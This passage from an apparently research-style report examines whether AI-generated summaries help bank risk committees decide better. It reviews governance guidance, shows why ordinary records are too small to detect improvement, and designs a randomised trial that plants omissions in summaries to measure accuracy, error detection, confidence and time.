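Researchers have used planted errors to measure attention, as in the trial with doctors in Pakistan, but there is little evidence that planting errors improves a committee's later decisions. The closest support is Shaw and Nave's experiment, in which quick feedback combined with payment helped people override wrong answers.

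The bank should plant errors in an old pack rather than a live one. A false figure in a live pack could affect a real vote and would remain in the company's records. A director who has been fooled may also assume that the next genuine mistake is another test. The bank should include sound summaries as well and count false alarms, because a member who objects to everything will catch every error. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how many a committee would catch. If it catches four of eight in a year, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

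### What the governance guidance asks for

Pantelides sets out five principles for AI in board papers: human review, openness about where AI was used, data security, accountability of the executive who presents the paper, and tools that suit board work. In another of the institute's reports, *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations*, Dotto (2026) also asks organisations to make AI output traceable to its sources and to document human overrides. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland's November guidance note, *Digital Boardroom Governance*, covers AI-generated meeting records, including which version counts if a transcript and the approved minutes differ.

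| Advice from the institute | Evidence that it improves decisions |
|---|---|
| A person reviews AI output before it reaches the board | Tested in other settings, where reviewers caught some errors and missed many |
| Directors do not rely on the summary alone | Apparently no test of the instruction; people who have a summary seldom open its sources |
| The organisation is open about its use of AI | Apparently untested; the reminder tested by Bo and colleagues is the closest, and it helped on one of two tasks |
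| Staff can trace output to its sources | Indirect; in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, people caught wrong data when they had a record to compare it with |
| The organisation documents overrides | Apparently untested |

Data security and executive accountability can be worthwhile even if they don't make decisions more accurate. Neither report's principles include planting errors or recording a view first, though researchers have tested the latter more directly than most of the advice in the table.

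AICD's *AI use by directors and boards* also holds that a summary cannot replace a director's own reading. *Using AI in the Boardroom*, a memorandum from the consultancy PwC by DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz, agrees and recommends deciding in advance what happens when a director's AI output contradicts management's figures. The director would first go to a designated contact in management, which would settle honest mistakes quickly. But managers can explain a warning away, as they did at JPMorgan, so the director also needs a direct route to the committee's chair.

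The institute's figures describe practices and opinions, not decisions. In Dotto's survey, 46 of 73 respondents had a person audit AI-generated content, but the survey did not measure how many errors these checks caught. Pantelides reports that 48% of organisations that give authors structured feedback rate their board packs "weak" or "poor", compared with 81% of those that don't. This difference may arise because better-run organisations are more likely to give feedback.

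*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates four outcomes: following right advice, following wrong advice, overriding right advice and overriding wrong advice. An override log covers only the last two, so it misses every case of over-reliance. Logging agreements as well would not solve this unless someone later established which recommendations were right.

### Why ordinary records cannot tell

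Suppose a bank introduces source links and wants to know whether its committee now decides better. Assume, generously, that it can establish which decisions were right, and that the share rises from 60% to 70%. The number of independent decisions it needs in each arm, meaning with links and without them, is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

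Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of right decisions in the two arms. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if links make no difference, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that if the ten-point rise is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time. The result is:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

The bank therefore needs about 706 decisions in total. A committee that makes 40 decisions a year would need almost 18 years to reach that number. Detecting a rise of five points instead of ten would require about 1,470 decisions in each arm.

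If the bank compares the 40 decisions from the year before the change with the 40 from the year after, it has only about a 15% chance of detecting the improvement, and roughly a one-in-seven chance of seeing worse results in the second year. Even these estimates are optimistic, because decisions made in the same property market are not independent, and the committee could get a new chair or rents could recover in the same year that the links are introduced.

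### A feasible trial

Several organisations could learn more in a few months by having directors decide old cases. They could follow Everett and colleagues, who used unpublished cases based on real patients so that the AI could not have learned the answers in training. The scorers in that study did not know which group each answer came from.

Suppose 16 banks and insurers each provide six directors, split at random into two panels of three. Each of the 32 panels decides 18 disguised past lending cases over three mornings, with 15 minutes to read each 20-page file and 15 to discuss it. At 65 seconds a page, a file takes about 22 minutes to read, so nobody can finish it in time, which recreates the overload of a real committee pack. The trial takes 864 hours of directors' time.

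Each panel sees six cases in each of three formats:

- the full papers without a summary
- an AI summary, with the papers attached
- the same summary, with each claim linked to its source passage

The organisers randomly choose the format for each case and rotate the formats across panels, so that the easy cases don't all end up in one format. Every panel uses all three formats, so differences in skill between panels largely cancel out.

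For half of the cases in each format, the organisers choose a fact that should change the decision, such as a developer's request to defer interest, and make the summary omit or misstate it. The other summaries are sound. Panels with the full papers don't see the faulty summary but have to find the same fact.

The trial should measure four things separately:

- **Accuracy.** Credit experts who know neither the outcome nor the format judge the right decision from the complete file, with unlimited time. The organisers also compare decisions with what happened to each loan, which guards against the experts' shared habits.
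- **Error detection.** Observers record whether a panel finds the key fact, and how often it objects to something that was correct.
- **Confidence.** Members privately record a decision, their confidence and how well they feel they understand the case, both before and after the discussion. This would show whether a summary makes people feel better informed without improving their decisions.
- **Time.** Software records how long members spend on the summary and on the papers, and which links they open.

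Panels should also be able to send a case back for more information. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest counting how often people suspend judgement, as a further measure of over-reliance.

The trial has 96 faulty-summary cases in each format, enough to detect a rise in the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, which needs about 95 by the same formula. For accuracy, it has 192 decisions in each format and could reliably detect only a rise from 60% to about 74%. Detecting a rise to 70% would require about 30 organisations. The organisers should choose one main comparison in advance, such as linked against unlinked summaries, because testing every pair makes a false positive more likely.

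Real summaries probably have serious faults far less than half the time, so the organisers should report accuracy for sound and faulty summaries separately. Suppose panels are right 60% of the time with the full papers, 70% with a sound summary and 45% with a faulty one. Summaries would then improve decisions on average if fewer than 40% of them had a serious fault. Each bank could check a sample of its own summaries to estimate whether its fault rate is below that threshold.

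### What the trial would still miss

Directors who know that researchers are watching will probably check more carefully than they would at the end of a long meeting. They will also learn that some summaries contain errors. The trial would therefore tend to overestimate how many faults a committee catches in ordinary use. A trial of three mornings is too short to show whether members stop opening links after a year of finding nothing wrong.

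The panels would judge borrowers they have never met, without their usual chair or a chief risk officer to question. An actor with a script could answer some questions but could not reproduce years of working together. Organisations that volunteer may also be unusually careful about AI.

Past lending cases leave out much of a risk committee's work. They contain few of the rare disasters that matter most, and a fact that management never wrote down cannot appear in any of the three formats. The trial also would not show whether a committee that spots a warning then stops the lending.

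By the time the organisers publish their results, most of the banks will probably also have replaced the model that wrote the summaries. The organisers could have the new model summarise the same 18 files and count its omissions within a day, but they would need new panels to learn how directors respond to those summaries.
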